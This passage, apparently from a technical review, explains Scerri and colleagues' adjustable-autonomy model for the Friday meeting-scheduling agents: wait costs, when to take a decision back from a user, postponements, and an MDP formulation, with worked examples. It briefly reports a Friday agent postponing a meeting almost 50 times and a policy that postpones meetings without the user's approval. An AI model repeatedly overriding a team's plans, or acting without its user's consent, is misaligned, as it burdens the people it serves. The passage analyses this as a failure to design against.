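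The second is the response probability P(t), which describes how likely a reply is at each moment. The area under its curve up to a given time is the chance of a reply by then. The researchers used average reply times of five minutes at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device and two days for a request to give a talk. They thought a constant chance of a reply in each minute was a reasonable approximation for people who move around. Under that approximation, if the average is an hour, half of the replies come within 42 minutes, but 14% take more than two hours.

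The third element is wait cost, W(t), the total harm to the team if the decision is still unmade at time t. It never falls, and it rises faster for a big meeting than for a small one. It stops rising at the deadline, L. The agent can still get an answer after L, but further delay does no additional harm.

The fourth is the coordination change, which in this model has a fixed cost and moves the team further from the deadline. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes at its scheduled start, the wait cost then grows as slowly as it did 15 minutes earlier.

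Scerri and colleagues chose these elements because their experience suggested that they mattered most across many kinds of joint activity, and noted that designers could add others in the same way. The most obvious omission is the nuisance of being interrupted, which was central to Horvitz's work. This model penalizes only the delay, not the act of asking a question.

### The value of A, H and HA

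If the agent decides immediately, the value is the quality of its decision at time 0 minus the wait cost at time 0:

EU(A) = Q_A(0) − W(0)

This assumes that the agent needs no time to decide.

If the agent hands the decision to the human and waits without limit, the reply could come at any moment. A reply at time t is worth Q_H(t) − W(t). Multiplying this by the probability of a reply at that moment, and adding up the results over all moments, gives the expected utility. The sum has two parts because the wait cost stops growing at the deadline:

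EU(H) = ∫₀ᴸ P(t)·[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + ∫ from L to ∞ of P(t)·[Q_H(t) − W(L)] dt

If the agent takes control back at time T, the first part covers replies that arrive before T. The second is the agent's own decision at T, multiplied by the probability that it has to make one:

EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)·[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_A(T) − W(T)] · ∫ from T to ∞ of P(t) dt

Longer strategies work the same way, with one term for each period in which a particular person or agent has control.

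These equations hold whatever the shapes of the three functions. To get numbers from them, the researchers worked out a simple case. The agent's decision always has quality a, and the human's always has quality b. The human replies at a constant rate r, which is 1 divided by the average reply time, so P(t) = r·exp(−rt). Until the deadline the wait cost is

W(t) = w·exp(wt)

An exponential cost means that a long delay is much worse than a short one, and it also keeps the mathematics simple. The number w does two jobs, because it is both the cost at time 0 and the rate at which the cost grows. The three values are then

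EU(A) = a − w

EU(H) = b − [w/(r − w)] · [r − w·exp(−(r − w)L)]

EU(HA) = b − [w/(r − w)] · [r − w·exp(−(r − w)T)] − (b − a)·exp(−rT)

The last two start from b, the value of an immediate answer from the human, and subtract the expected wait cost. HA also loses b − a in decision quality if the agent has to decide for itself, which happens with probability exp(−rT).

### When to take the decision back

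The agent can find the best T by comparing what it gains and loses by waiting a little longer. The human replies in the next minute with probability about r. A reply gives the team a decision worth b instead of one worth a, so the expected gain from waiting is r(b − a) per minute. The loss is the increase in the wait cost over that minute. Here the wait cost rises at a rate of w²·exp(wt), slowly at first and then increasingly fast.

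The agent should therefore wait while the gain is larger than the loss, and take control back when they are equal:

w²·exp(wT) = r(b − a)

Taking logarithms and dividing by w gives

T = ln( r(b − a) / w² ) / w

Scerri and colleagues noted that differentiating the expected utility gives the best time for a transfer. They did not print the resulting formula, but it follows from their equation for HA.

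The same rule applied to the three o'clock meeting in five-minute steps, because each wait had an expected gain of 3 and only the first had a penalty smaller than that.

If r(b − a) is less than w², the wait cost is too high from the start, and the agent should decide immediately. If r(b − a) is more than w²·exp(wL), the wait cost never rises fast enough to justify taking control back, even just before the deadline. In this model, waiting adds no further cost after the deadline, so the agent should leave the decision with the human indefinitely.

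### A worked example

Suppose the agent's decision is worth 2 and the user's is worth 10. Time is in minutes, w is 0.1 and the deadline is 60 minutes away. The wait cost is 0.1 at the start, 0.7 after 20 minutes, 5.5 after 40 minutes and 40 at the deadline. The table gives the value of each strategy for users with different average reply times. H(5)A is the strategy with Friday's old five-minute limit.

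| Average reply time | A | H | H(5)A | HA with the best time limit | Best time to take control back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.9 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 51 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 1.9 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1.9 | −7.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 26 minutes |
| 5 hours | 1.9 | −24.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10 minutes |

If a user replies in five minutes on average, the agent's plan to take control back after 51 minutes makes little difference, because she will almost certainly have answered by then. H and HA are therefore both worth about 9.8. With the five-minute limit, however, there is a 37% chance that the agent will take control before she replies and make a much worse decision itself.

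A user who takes an hour on average has a 37% chance of not replying by the deadline, when the wait cost is 40. That possibility alone lowers the value of H by about 15, and H ends up worth much less than acting at once. With HA, the agent takes control back after 26 minutes. The probability of a reply in the next minute is then about 1.7%, so waiting another minute has an expected gain of 0.13, which equals the increase in the wait cost. The user answers by then only 35% of the time, but that is enough to make HA worth twice as much as the agent acting alone.

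If the user takes five hours on average to answer, asking her adds only about 0.09 to the value of acting immediately, and any realistic penalty for interrupting her would cancel that gain. Even with no penalty, the agent should not ask if she takes more than about 13 hours on average.

The best time limit is much more sensitive to the wait cost than to the other quantities. Because r and b − a appear inside a logarithm, doubling either adds only seven minutes to T. If w doubles to 0.2, the best time limit for the one-hour user falls from 26 minutes to 6. If w falls to 0.05, the agent should never take control back, and H is worth 9.5. A designer with only a rough estimate of how quickly the team's losses grow can therefore choose the wrong strategy, even with accurate estimates of reply times and decision quality.

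If the agent's decision is worth 9 instead of 2, the agent loses little by deciding itself. The best limit for the one-hour user is then 5.1 minutes, so the five-minute limit is nearly ideal. Scerri and colleagues likewise calculated that H(5)A has a high value when the user and the agent decide about equally well, and a very low value when the user's decision is worth ten times as much as the agent's.

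The best time limit also changes if the user moves. Suppose the agent asks a user at her desk, and she leaves the building after 30 minutes without answering. Her average reply time rises from five minutes to an hour. The wait cost is now growing by 0.20 a minute, which exceeds the expected gain from waiting, now down to 0.13. The agent should therefore take control back at once instead of at 51 minutes, unless it expects her to return soon.

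### Should the agent ever take control back?

The calculation above gives the best moment before the deadline to take control back, but the agent must also compare this with never doing so. Scerri and colleagues gave the condition in their Lemma 1. In words, a strategy that leaves the decision with somebody else gets better if the agent adds a final A when, at some moment before the deadline,

expected wait cost if the agent keeps waiting − wait cost so far > human's decision quality − agent's decision quality

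The left side is the team's expected loss from further delay, and the right side is its gain from getting the human's answer. In the worked example, the right side is always 8. For the one-hour user, the left side at the start is 17.8 − 0.1 = 17.7, which is more than 8, so the agent should plan to take the decision back.

The condition has to hold at only one moment, which need not be the first. For the user who replies in 15 minutes on average, the left side is 1.9 at the start, so the agent should hand her the decision. If she hasn't replied after 40 minutes, the wait cost is about to grow steeply and the left side is about 15. The agent should therefore ask her but plan to take over if she doesn't reply.

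The integral for the future wait cost in the article's inequality mistakenly stops at the deadline, so it leaves out the cost when no reply has come by then. For the one-hour user, this reduces the left side of the inequality at the start from 17.7 to 2.8, and the left side never reaches 8 later. A designer who applied the printed inequality would leave the decision with her indefinitely, although H is worth −7.8 and HA is worth 3.8. The article's verbal explanation, based on comparing the expected cost of continued waiting with the difference in decision quality, is correct.

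The lemma shows that the agent has more reason to take control back if the wait cost grows faster, if its own decisions are closer in quality to the human's, or if the human is less likely to reply. It also implies that if the wait cost grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over the decision should leave it with the human indefinitely.

Suppose that each minute of waiting lowers the team's total by 0.05, with the one-hour user and the same decision qualities as before. The expected gain from waiting is 0.13 a minute, which exceeds this loss, so asking is worthwhile, and H is worth 10 − 60 × 0.05 = 7. After three hours of silence, the team has lost 9, more than the 8 it hoped to gain by asking. Taking the decision back would not recover that loss. If the agent decides now, the total is 2 − 9 = −7. If it keeps waiting, the expected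 further wait is still an hour, so the expected total is 10 − 9 − 3 = −2. Waiting remains better by the same margin after six hours or ten.

If the wait cost is 0.2 per minute instead, waiting loses more than it gains from the start, so the agent should decide immediately. When the wait cost per minute and the chance of a reply are both constant, the agent therefore never needs a time limit and only has to choose between the two one-shot transfers, A and H. A large total wait cost doesn't change this, because only the cost of further waiting matters at each moment.

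The result assumes that the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the user has been silent. In practice, three hours without a reply would suggest that the user has not seen the question, and a reply in the next minute would be less likely than it was at the start. An agent that took this into account might do better to give up.

### What the model implied for Friday

The wait cost accelerates in a meeting because people who have gathered in a room become impatient. The researchers therefore used the exponential cost when they applied the model to Friday, along with their rough estimates of reply times and decision quality. They calculated the values of several strategies for two kinds of meeting and three user locations.

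For a small meeting with the user as an active participant, having the agent decide immediately (A) was worth 14.8. If she was in her office, handing her the decision with a plan to take it back (HA) was worth 41.9, and handing it over without such a plan (H) was worth −277. If she was away from the department, the value of HA fell to 31.4 and that of H to about −60 million. For a large meeting with her as a passive participant, again with her away, HA and A were both worth 14.6, so there was nothing to gain by waiting for her.

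From these calculations, Scerri and colleagues predicted that Friday should never use H and that most of its strategies should end with Friday making the decision itself. They also predicted that it would need different strategies for different meetings and locations, would have to change strategy when its user moved, and would occasionally fail badly if it always followed the same one.

The prediction about H depends heavily on the exponential cost. The value of −60 million is not a realistic estimate of the harm from a small meeting starting late, and arises because the assumed cost keeps multiplying until the deadline. The negative sign is more credible than the size, since people in a meeting room do lose more and more as they wait, and the first version of Friday had shown the harm an agent can do by waiting indefinitely. When costs grow steadily instead, the same model can favour H.

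Scerri and colleagues also compared the model with results from another group's robots. In 2001, Goodrich, Olsen, Crandall and Palmer had reported an experiment on how well robots performed under four control systems when their human operator neglected them. In the first, the operator drove the robot directly. In the second, the operator chose waypoints and the robot worked out how to reach them. In the third, the operator marked regions of interest and the robot could choose its own waypoints. In the fourth, the robot was fully autonomous. The more autonomy a robot had, the less its performance suffered from neglect.

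Scerri and colleagues represented the first two systems as H, the third as HDH and the fourth as A. They treated neglect as a lower chance of a reply. For the waypoint system, they assumed a lower decision quality than for direct driving, because the operator's instructions were less detailed, and a gentler wait cost, because the robot needed instructions less often. The resulting curves had the same general shape as the experimental ones. This is modest support for the model, because the researchers already had the results and chose the parameters themselves. It does show that the same four elements can describe a very different kind of team.

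### No strategy is best everywhere

In the equations, HA is the same as A when the time limit T is zero and the same as H when T is infinite. An agent that can choose any time limit and ask without cost therefore never does worse with HA than with A or H. This advantage depends on being able to choose the limit, because any particular limit is wrong for some users, as the five-minute limit was for most of those in the table.

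Adding more steps does not always help either. A postponement gives the user more time to answer, but it has a cost. When Scerri and colleagues compared HDA with H over a range of reply rates and wait costs, each was better in part of the range. Their other two lemmas, on when a postponement is worth its cost and how many an agent should make, likewise gave no single best number of postponements.

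They concluded that no transfer-of-control strategy is best in all situations, and that a one-shot transfer can beat a longer strategy even in a team. A particular action may help only in a narrow range of conditions, so a poor choice of strategy can do serious harm. A designer can use the lemmas to rule out many strategies before the agent starts work, given rough estimates of how quickly people reply, how good their decisions are and how fast the wait cost rises.

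## Moving the deadline to buy time

In the worked example, the agent had two poor options after 26 minutes without a reply from the user, who takes an hour on average. It could make a decision worth 2 when she could have made one worth 10, or keep waiting while the team's losses grew faster and faster. With a coordination change, written D, the agent can instead tell the others that the meeting will start later, then keep waiting for her with smaller losses to the team.

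Scerri and colleagues describe a coordination change with two numbers, the time it gains and the harm that the change itself does to the team. A 15-minute postponement, for example, gains 15 minutes. The team suffers all of the harm as soon as the agent makes the change, even if no answer arrives in the extra time.

If Friday waits without moving the meeting, the other attendees hear nothing and walk to the room for three o'clock as planned. This can be sensible the day before a meeting, when waiting does almost no harm and the user doesn't yet know whether she will be on time. At five to three, waiting leaves people sitting in the room, while postponing the meeting lets them stay at their desks.

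Cancelling a meeting also counted as a coordination change. The user could also request a postponement to give herself time to get there, and Friday would tell the other Fridays, which told their own users. Agents in other teams could put tasks that don't depend on the missing decision first, move a role to a different team member, or have the team pursue its goal in a completely different way. In their analysis of Goodrich's robots, Scerri and colleagues even counted a robot's ability to choose its own waypoints as a coordination change, because the operator no longer had to supply them.

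Postponing a meeting mostly inconveniences the people who would have been on time. The absent user may lose nothing and may even welcome the extra 15 minutes, so an agent that considered only her interests would postpone far too often. The estimated inconvenience varied by a factor of about ten from one meeting to another.

### Setting the clock back

Write d for the size of the postponement, c for its price and Δ for the moment when the agent makes it. If the user replies at some later time t, her reply is worth

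Q_H(t) − W(Δ) − [W(t − d) − W(Δ − d)] − c

The first term is the quality of her decision. W(Δ) is the wait cost that had built up before the postponement, which the team doesn't get back. The expression in square brackets is the wait cost since then, measured on a clock that runs d minutes behind the real one. (The article prints this calculation twice, with different signs. The version here follows its equation for the strategy HDHA. In the other version a reply would gain value the longer the team waited for it, which can't be right.)

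Moving the deadline helps only because the wait cost rises exponentially, so setting the clock back returns the team to the early part of the curve, where the cost rises slowly. If each minute of waiting added the same cost, setting the clock back 15 minutes would not slow the rise, and the agent would incur c for no benefit. Scerri and colleagues noted that postponing helps in fewer situations when the wait cost grows more slowly. Postponing after the deadline is also useless in their model, because the wait cost has stopped rising by then.

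The model assumes that a postponement makes people who have already waited for 26 minutes as patient as they were after 11. This probably overstates the benefit of postponing, because repeated delays annoy people. A designer can account for the annoyance by increasing the penalty for postponing, but the penalty then has to depend on how long people have already waited.

### The slow replier again

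In the worked example, the wait cost has reached 1.33 by minute 26 and is rising by 0.133 a minute, so the agent would normally decide then.

Suppose it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes instead. The clock goes back to minute 11, where the wait cost rises by only 0.03 a minute. Waiting is then worthwhile for another 15 minutes, until the clock reaches minute 26 and the cost is again rising by 0.133 a minute. The gains and losses over those 15 minutes are as follows.

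- The chance that the user replies is 1 − e^(−15/60), or 22%. A reply is worth 8 more than the agent's own decision, so the expected gain is 0.221 × 8 = 1.77.
- If she doesn't reply, which has a probability of 78%, the wait cost rises by 1.04 over the 15 minutes. This contributes 0.81 to the expected loss. The cases in which she replies partway through contribute another 0.08, for a total of 0.89.

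The difference is 1.77 − 0.89 = 0.88, so the agent should postpone the meeting if the cost of postponing is below 0.88 and decide immediately if it is higher. Waiting the same 15 minutes without postponing would have an expected cost of 3.98 and the same expected gain of 1.77, so the agent wouldn't do it.

The postponement is worth 0.88 if the agent learns nothing while it waits. Scerri and colleagues also wanted postponements to give Friday time to gather information for itself. If 15 more minutes of location readings raised the value of the agent's decision from 2 to 4, the postponement would be worth about 2.4, since the agent still has a 78% chance of having to decide.

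An agent that plans ahead can do better than postponing at the last moment. A postponement at minute 11 also reduces the wait cost between minutes 11 and 26, and in this example it is worth making at any cost up to about 1.38. However, the user may have been about to answer, and then the team incurs the cost of a postponement it didn't need. This matters less when the cost of postponing is lower. At a cost of 0.5, the agent should postpone within a minute of asking.

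### When a delay is worth its price

Scerri and colleagues put the general condition in their Lemma 2. Take a strategy with no coordination change and insert one at some moment. The new strategy is better if and only if

expected wait cost without the change − expected wait cost with it > price of the change

The lemma compares the same plan with and without a postponement. In the example, if the plan is to wait until minute 41 in any case, a postponement at minute 26 reduces the expected wait cost from 3.98 to 0.89, so it passes the test if it costs less than 3.1. But waiting until minute 41 is a bad plan without a postponement. A designer who applied the lemma to it might accept a postponement that costs 2 when deciding at minute 26 would have been better. Comparing the best plan with a postponement to the best plan without one corrects this, and lowers the threshold to 0.88.

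A postponement helps most when the user is neither almost certain to reply nor very unlikely to. If she usually answers quickly, she will probably answer soon after the postponement, or before the agent needs one. If she hardly ever answers, she probably won't use the extra time. The table shows both effects for the four users of the worked example. In each case, the agent can postpone once, by 15 minutes, when it would otherwise decide. The last column is the product of the two before it and gives the value of the option to postpone when the agent first asks. It does not include the penalty for postponing.

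| Average reply time | When the agent would otherwise decide | Chance of no reply by then | Value of postponing at that moment | Value when the agent first asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.004% | 4.83 | 0.0002 |
| 15 minutes | 40 minutes | 7% | 2.74 | 0.19 |
| 1 hour | 26 minutes | 65% | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 5 hours | 10 minutes | 97% | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The five-minute user would very likely reply if given 15 more minutes, but she has almost always replied long before the agent needs to extend the deadline. The five-hour user nearly always needs more time, but 15 more minutes gives her only a 5% chance of replying.

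Scerri and colleagues' estimates for Friday suggest that adding one postponement between asking the user and deciding (HDA) often doesn't improve on the same strategy without it (HA). They compared the two strategies for two kinds of meeting and three user locations. HDA had the higher value in only one of the six cases, a small meeting with the user in her office, and then by 42.05 to 41.9. When the user was away from the department, the postponement lowered the value from 31.4 to 28.0 for a small meeting and from 14.6 to 7.7 for a large one. The model leaves out the user's movements, so it doesn't account for the chance that she will return to her desk during the extra time.

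Postponements can still be useful as insurance. When Scerri and colleagues plotted the value of HDHA and of H against reply rates and wait costs, H lost value much more sharply where replies were slow and costs rose quickly. They found that, in general, the more transfers of control a strategy contained, the less its value depended on those two quantities. An agent with poor estimates of both might therefore accept a slightly lower value in the typical case to avoid a very bad outcome.

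### How many delays

The agent might benefit from postponing more than once. In the example, the clock reads 26 again 15 minutes after the first postponement, so the agent faces the same choice as before, and another 15-minute postponement is again worth 0.88. If the penalty stayed at 0.5, the agent would postpone every 15 minutes until the user replied, however long that took.

Realistically, the penalty for postponing the deadline rises each time. If the first three penalties are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the agent should postpone twice, since the third penalty exceeds 0.88. If they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, it should postpone eight times. If the first penalty is 1, it shouldn't postpone at all at this point. The choice of penalties can make any number of postponements optimal.

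According to Lemma 3, for every whole number K there is some combination of wait cost, reply probabilities and decision qualities for which the best strategy contains exactly K coordination changes. In practice the number tends to be small. In randomly generated teams with up to 25 possible decision makers, the best strategy usually had fewer than eight actions of any kind.

Scerri and colleagues pointed out that a postponement slows the growth of the wait cost, which leaves less for the next one to save. This limits the number of postponements, as does their rising cost. If the agent in the example is determined to wait until minute 41, the first 15-minute postponement at minute 26 saves 3.1, and a second one at the same moment saves only 0.7.

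Many small postponements are also worse than one large one, even before counting the annoyance. In the example, a single 5-minute postponement at minute 26 is worth 0.14. Three of them, each made when the agent would otherwise decide, are worth 0.38 in total, allowing for the chance that the user replies before the later ones. One 15-minute postponement gives the user the same extra time but is worth 0.88, because it moves the clock back to minute 11 at once. Each small postponement moves it back only to minute 21, so the team spends all 15 minutes on the steep part of the curve.

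A short strategy with one large coordination change may disrupt a team less than a longer one with several small changes. Scerri and colleagues saw the danger of repeated changes in strategies such as ADHADH, in which the agent keeps taking and returning control. One agent made the same mistake on a much larger scale, postponing a meeting almost 50 times.

Scerri and colleagues treat each agent separately in their calculations, although a postponement affects everyone in the meeting. If one user's Friday is about to postpone the meeting, another user's Friday could wait for that instead of asking its own user. They left reasoning about other agents' plans to future work, warning that it would make the problem considerably more complex.

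### Moving the decision around the team

Some deadlines are hard to move. An office meeting can start late, but an aircraft in flight uses fuel while its operator thinks. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) considered teams with many unmanned aircraft and a few people. They argued that asking a person for a decision is harder in such a team than between one person and one agent, because things keep happening while the decision is pending and because the people and machines involved are in different places.

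Their 2004 design concerned decisions about coordination itself, such as who should take on a task. Software usually makes these decisions inside a single large protocol, a fixed procedure that every team member follows, which gives a person no obvious place to step in. The design instead treated each decision as a separate role, called a coordination role, so that software could reason about each one and work out when a person's input might be useful.

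A mobile agent, a program that can move between computers, did this reasoning. It carried a transfer-of-control strategy planned in advance, took the decision around the team, and either got an answer from a person or made the decision itself.

Suppose no aircraft has accepted the job of photographing a bridge. A mobile agent could take the question to one operator and wait there as long as its strategy allowed. If she was too busy to reply, it could go to a second operator or assign an aircraft itself. Meanwhile, the aircraft could continue with jobs that didn't depend on the answer.

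Friday couldn't ask someone else whether the user would attend a meeting, because only the user and Friday itself could decide that. If somebody else is qualified to answer, a mobile agent can gain time for the decision without asking the rest of the team to accept a later deadline. Each visit takes time, so the agent needs to know how long to stay with one operator before moving on, which depends on the same reply times, decision qualities and wait costs as before.

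The 2004 paper reported initial results from interactions between many aircraft and a few people. These results provide much less evidence for judging the design than Friday's months of daily use.

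## Computing the best strategy with a Markov decision process

Scerri and colleagues turned the problem of finding the best strategy into a Markov decision process, so that an agent doesn't have to compute the expected utility of every strategy and compare them. With 25 possible decision makers, there are about 7.7 billion strategies of seven steps, even if strategies that differ only in their time limits count as one.

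An MDP is much smaller because it assigns a value to each situation the agent could be in, and many strategies pass through the same situations. If the designer divides the time before the deadline into 60 steps, 25 decision makers give only 1,500 situations in which somebody has control and no reply has come. The best action in each of these situations also determines the best time limits, because the agent takes control back when it reaches a situation where doing so is best.

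### States, actions and rewards

In the basic MDP, a state has three features: who has control of the decision, what reply that person or agent has given, if any, and the time. The process ends when a reply or the deadline arrives. Until then, the agent can wait, make a coordination change, or transfer control to anyone who can make the decision. The table gives the result of each action.

| Action | What happens | Reward |
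|---|---|---|
| Transfer control to somebody else | They reply by the next step, or they don't | Minus the increase in wait cost over the step |
| Wait | Whoever has control replies by the next step, or they don't | Minus the increase in wait cost over the step |
| Make a coordination change (D) | The clock goes back at once, with no time for a reply | Minus the price of the change |

When a person or agent replies, the reward equals the quality of their decision. An agent that can decide immediately receives the reward for its own decision as soon as it gives itself control.

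Scerri and colleagues printed the wait cost and the coordination-change cost without minus signs. An agent that maximised those rewards as printed would gain by keeping its team waiting. They describe both as costs in their explanation, so the table here subtracts them.

Their formula for the chance of a reply also needs care. It gives the area under the response-probability curve for the step, which is the chance, judged when the agent first asks, that the reply will come during that step. The MDP needs the chance of a reply during the step given that none has come so far, which is higher. Suppose a user takes an hour to reply on average and has been silent for an hour. The chance that she replies in the next ten minutes is 15%, but the area under the curve is only 6%. With the lower figure, the agent would stop waiting for her too soon.

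The state includes who has control but not how long they have had it. This is harmless if the chance of a reply stays the same from minute to minute, as the researchers usually assumed. If a long silence suggests that the user hasn't seen the question, the designer has to add the time since the agent asked to the state, which increases the number of states.

Scerri and colleagues wrote that the policy with the highest expected reward corresponds exactly to the best transfer-of-control strategy. However, the MDP differs from the strategy equations in two small ways. The agent can act only at the start of a step, so its time limits are whole numbers of steps. The MDP also stops at the deadline, whereas in the equations the human can still reply afterwards. The researchers listed no reward for reaching the deadline without a decision, so a designer has to choose one.

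### Three steps to a deadline

In a small example of how the agent finds a policy, the agent's decision is worth 2 and the human's is worth 10. The human has a 0.3 chance of replying during each step. Waiting reduces the total reward by 0.5 from step 0 to step 1, by 1.5 from step 1 to step 2, and by 6 from step 2 to the deadline at step 3. If no one has decided by the deadline, the agent decides.

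The calculation starts at the deadline and works backwards, assuming no reply so far.

- At step 3 the agent decides, which is worth 2.
- At step 2 deciding is worth 2, and waiting is worth −6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = −1.6. The agent should decide.
- At step 1 deciding is worth 2, and waiting is worth −1.5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9. The agent should wait.
- At step 0 deciding is worth 2, and asking is worth −0.5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2.9 = 4.53. The agent should ask.

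The best policy is therefore to ask the human, keep waiting at step 1, and decide at step 2. This is the strategy H(2)A, with the time limit counted in steps. The human replies in time in 51% of cases, and the policy is worth more than twice as much as deciding immediately.

### A delay that the state does not record

Now suppose that at step 2 the agent can also postpone the deadline. This costs 0.5 and moves the clock back to step 1.

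The agent can no longer work out the values in a single backward pass, because the values at steps 1 and 2 depend on each other. Value iteration instead repeats the calculation until the values settle. If step 1 is worth 2.9, postponing at step 2 is worth 2.9 − 0.5 = 2.4, which is better than deciding. That raises the value at step 1 to 3.18, which raises the value of postponing to 2.68, and so on. The values settle at 3.33 for step 2 and 3.83 for step 1. Asking at step 0 is worth 5.18.

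Under this policy, the agent postpones every time it returns to step 2, because the state there is the same no matter how many times the agent has already postponed.

Each round of postponing and waiting lowers the reward by 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, but its 0.3 chance of a decision worth 10 instead of 2 gives an expected gain of 2.4. As with the slow replier's 15-minute postponements, the agent is back where it was if no decision comes, so if one round is worth taking, every later one is too.

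If the human behaves as the model assumes, an agent that has reached step 2 postpones 3.3 times on average, and more than ten times in only about 3% of cases. But if she has left her handheld computer at home and can't reply, the agent will postpone forever, because its estimate of her chance of replying stays at 0.3.

The Friday agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times was following a learned rule, not an MDP. An MDP with this state could make the same mistake, even though it looks ahead and penalizes every postponement. To avoid this, the model must also represent how the harm from postponements builds up.

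Counting earlier postponements in the state solves this problem and lets the designer limit the number of postponements. In the example, the limit changes the value of asking at step 0 as follows.

| Postponements allowed | Value of asking at step 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.53 |
| 1 | 4.73 |
| 2 | 4.86 |
| 3 | 4.96 |
| No limit | 5.18 |

In this model, limiting postponements lowers the agent's expected value. A limit makes sense only because a constant penalty of 0.5 ignores people's growing annoyance. If the state includes the number of postponements so far, the designer can instead raise the penalty each time. With a penalty of 1 for the second postponement, its value is 2.9 − 1 = 1.9, which is less than the value of 2 for deciding, so the agent will stop after one postponement without an explicit limit.

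As with the slow replier, one large postponement can beat several small ones. Here, a single move from step 2 back to step 0 would beat even an endless series of small postponements if its penalty were less than 1.2. Scerri and colleagues gave this advantage as the reason the redesigned Friday did not repeat the mistake.

### Rewards for an agent in a team

The basic MDP uses the quality of the agent's own decision but does not include a way to calculate it. Scerri and colleagues supplied one for a common kind of problem, in which the agent acts for a user who has a role in a team activity. They added several features to the state, including three versions of how the user will perform the role:

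- what the team originally expected
- what the team expects now
- what the agent expects.

For example, the state may include the team's decision to move a 3:00 meeting to 3:15 and the agent's estimate that its user will arrive at 3:30. It also includes the status of the joint activity, such as whether the meeting has been cancelled.

The reward function then has six terms:

R = value of a reply − λ₁ · f₁(change from the original plan) − λ₂₁ · f₂₁(time) − λ₂₂ · f₂₂(gap between the team's and the agent's expectations) + λ₃ · f₃(status of the activity) − λ₄ · q(person contacted)

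The designer chooses each weight λ. Scerri and colleagues wrote the last term with a plus sign but described it as a cost, so this version subtracts it.

The first term is the quality of the decision if someone other than the agent replies. Only one person's reply determines the decision, so the term includes at most one reply.

The f₁ term is a penalty for coordination changes. It grows with the distance between the original plan and the current one, so the agent has a reason to keep the plan unless a change brings some other benefit.

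The f₂₁ term is the wait cost. It rewards an agent for keeping the team informed, either by making a decision or by telling them the plan has changed, and penalises it for leaving them without news.

The f₂₂ term penalises the agent when the team's expectations are wrong. If people expect the user at 3:15 and she arrives at 3:30, they have planned around the wrong time. The agent rarely knows when she will arrive, so the MDP averages this penalty over her possible arrival times.

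The f₃ term rewards the agent if the joint activity succeeds. This reward was implicit in the strategy equations, but without the f₃ term an MDP agent might avoid every penalty by cancelling everything.

The final term is the cost of contacting someone, which the strategy equations left out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team loses 0.1 for every minute the meeting moves from its original time and 0.3 for every minute by which the team's expectations are wrong. The meeting was originally at 3:00 and is now at 3:15. If the agent is sure that its user will arrive at 3:30, leaving the meeting at 3:15 loses 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 and moving it to 3:30 loses 3, so the agent should move it.

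If the user is equally likely to arrive at 3:15 or 3:30, leaving the meeting alone loses an average of 1.5 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 3.75. Moving it loses an average of 3 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 5.25, because there is a half chance that she will come 15 minutes early, so the agent should leave it alone. The quality of the agent's decision is calculated from averages like these, so a more uncertain agent makes decisions that are worth less, and asking the user becomes more attractive.

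The researchers also used the function for the auctions that chose a speaker. Here the team's expectation is to have a willing and capable presenter with enough time to prepare. The agent's expectation concerns whether it already has a good enough bid or is likely to get one in time. The status of the activity is mainly the quality of the best bid and its lead over the second best. If everybody has bid and one person's bid is clearly the best, the agent's decision is worth nearly as much as the human team leader's. With no postponements, the team's expectation never changes.

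The same function therefore works for two rather different decisions in one office. For each new application, the designer still has to write f₁, f₂₁, f₂₂, f₃ and q and choose their weights, which is most of the difficulty.

### The meeting MDP

Scerri and colleagues built a general MDP that Friday could apply to any meeting on its user's calendar. Its actions were the ones Friday could take in the three o'clock meeting. The MDP for each meeting had 2,800 states, mostly because the researchers divided time very finely.

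Friday can't observe when its user will arrive, so the state contains her location instead. If she is away from the department shortly before the meeting starts, she is unlikely to be on time. The MDP uses her location and a model of her behaviour to calculate how late she is likely to be. It also contains the probability that she will move in the next interval, for example from her office to the meeting room.

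The reward function takes the following form.

- **Postponements.** The penalty depends on how many times Friday has already rescheduled the meeting, how many people are attending, how long the postponement is, and how much time is left before the original start. The first three postponements have a finite penalty. The fourth has an infinite one, so Friday never makes it.
- **Lateness.** The researchers merged the wait cost and the penalty for wrong expectations into one term, because both come down to people sitting in a room waiting for the user. The term depends on how late she is and on the meeting. If she is on time or early, it is zero.
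- **The meeting itself.** If the meeting takes place and the user attends, the reward is the value of the meeting plus the value she adds to it. If it takes place without her, the reward is the value of the meeting alone. If it does not take place, the reward is zero.
- **Messages.** Contacting the user through her mobile phone costs more than opening a dialogue box on her workstation.

The lateness term penalises only late arrival, which can change Friday's choice. In the invented example with equal chances of arrival at 3:15 and 3:30, the general function favoured leaving the meeting at 3:15. With no penalty for early arrival, moving the meeting to 3:30 loses 3 instead of 5.25, while leaving it still loses 3.75, so Friday should move it. The penalty for postponing still accounts for the team's inconvenience from the later start.

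The MDP includes a reward for the meeting itself, so it can distinguish two mistakes that the old decision trees treated alike. Suppose a meeting is worth 5 without the user and 7 with her. If Friday wrongly announces that she won't attend and the others meet without her, the team loses 2. If Friday wrongly cancels the meeting, the team loses 7. When Friday knows little about its user's plans, it will therefore be much less likely to cancel than to say that she isn't coming.

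Scerri and colleagues followed one path through a policy for a class of meetings. In the first state, Friday asks the user. If this leads to a certain second state, Friday waits. If a particular third state comes next, Friday postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without the user's approval. This path is the strategy HD.

If the user had moved and put the process in a different state, Friday might have waited longer or announced the user's absence under the policy. The policy also gives an action for the state after the postponement, where HD stops.

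### When the user moves

The meeting MDP's states include the user's location, so Friday can switch strategies when the user moves. The three-step example, which leaves out postponements, shows how much switching can help.

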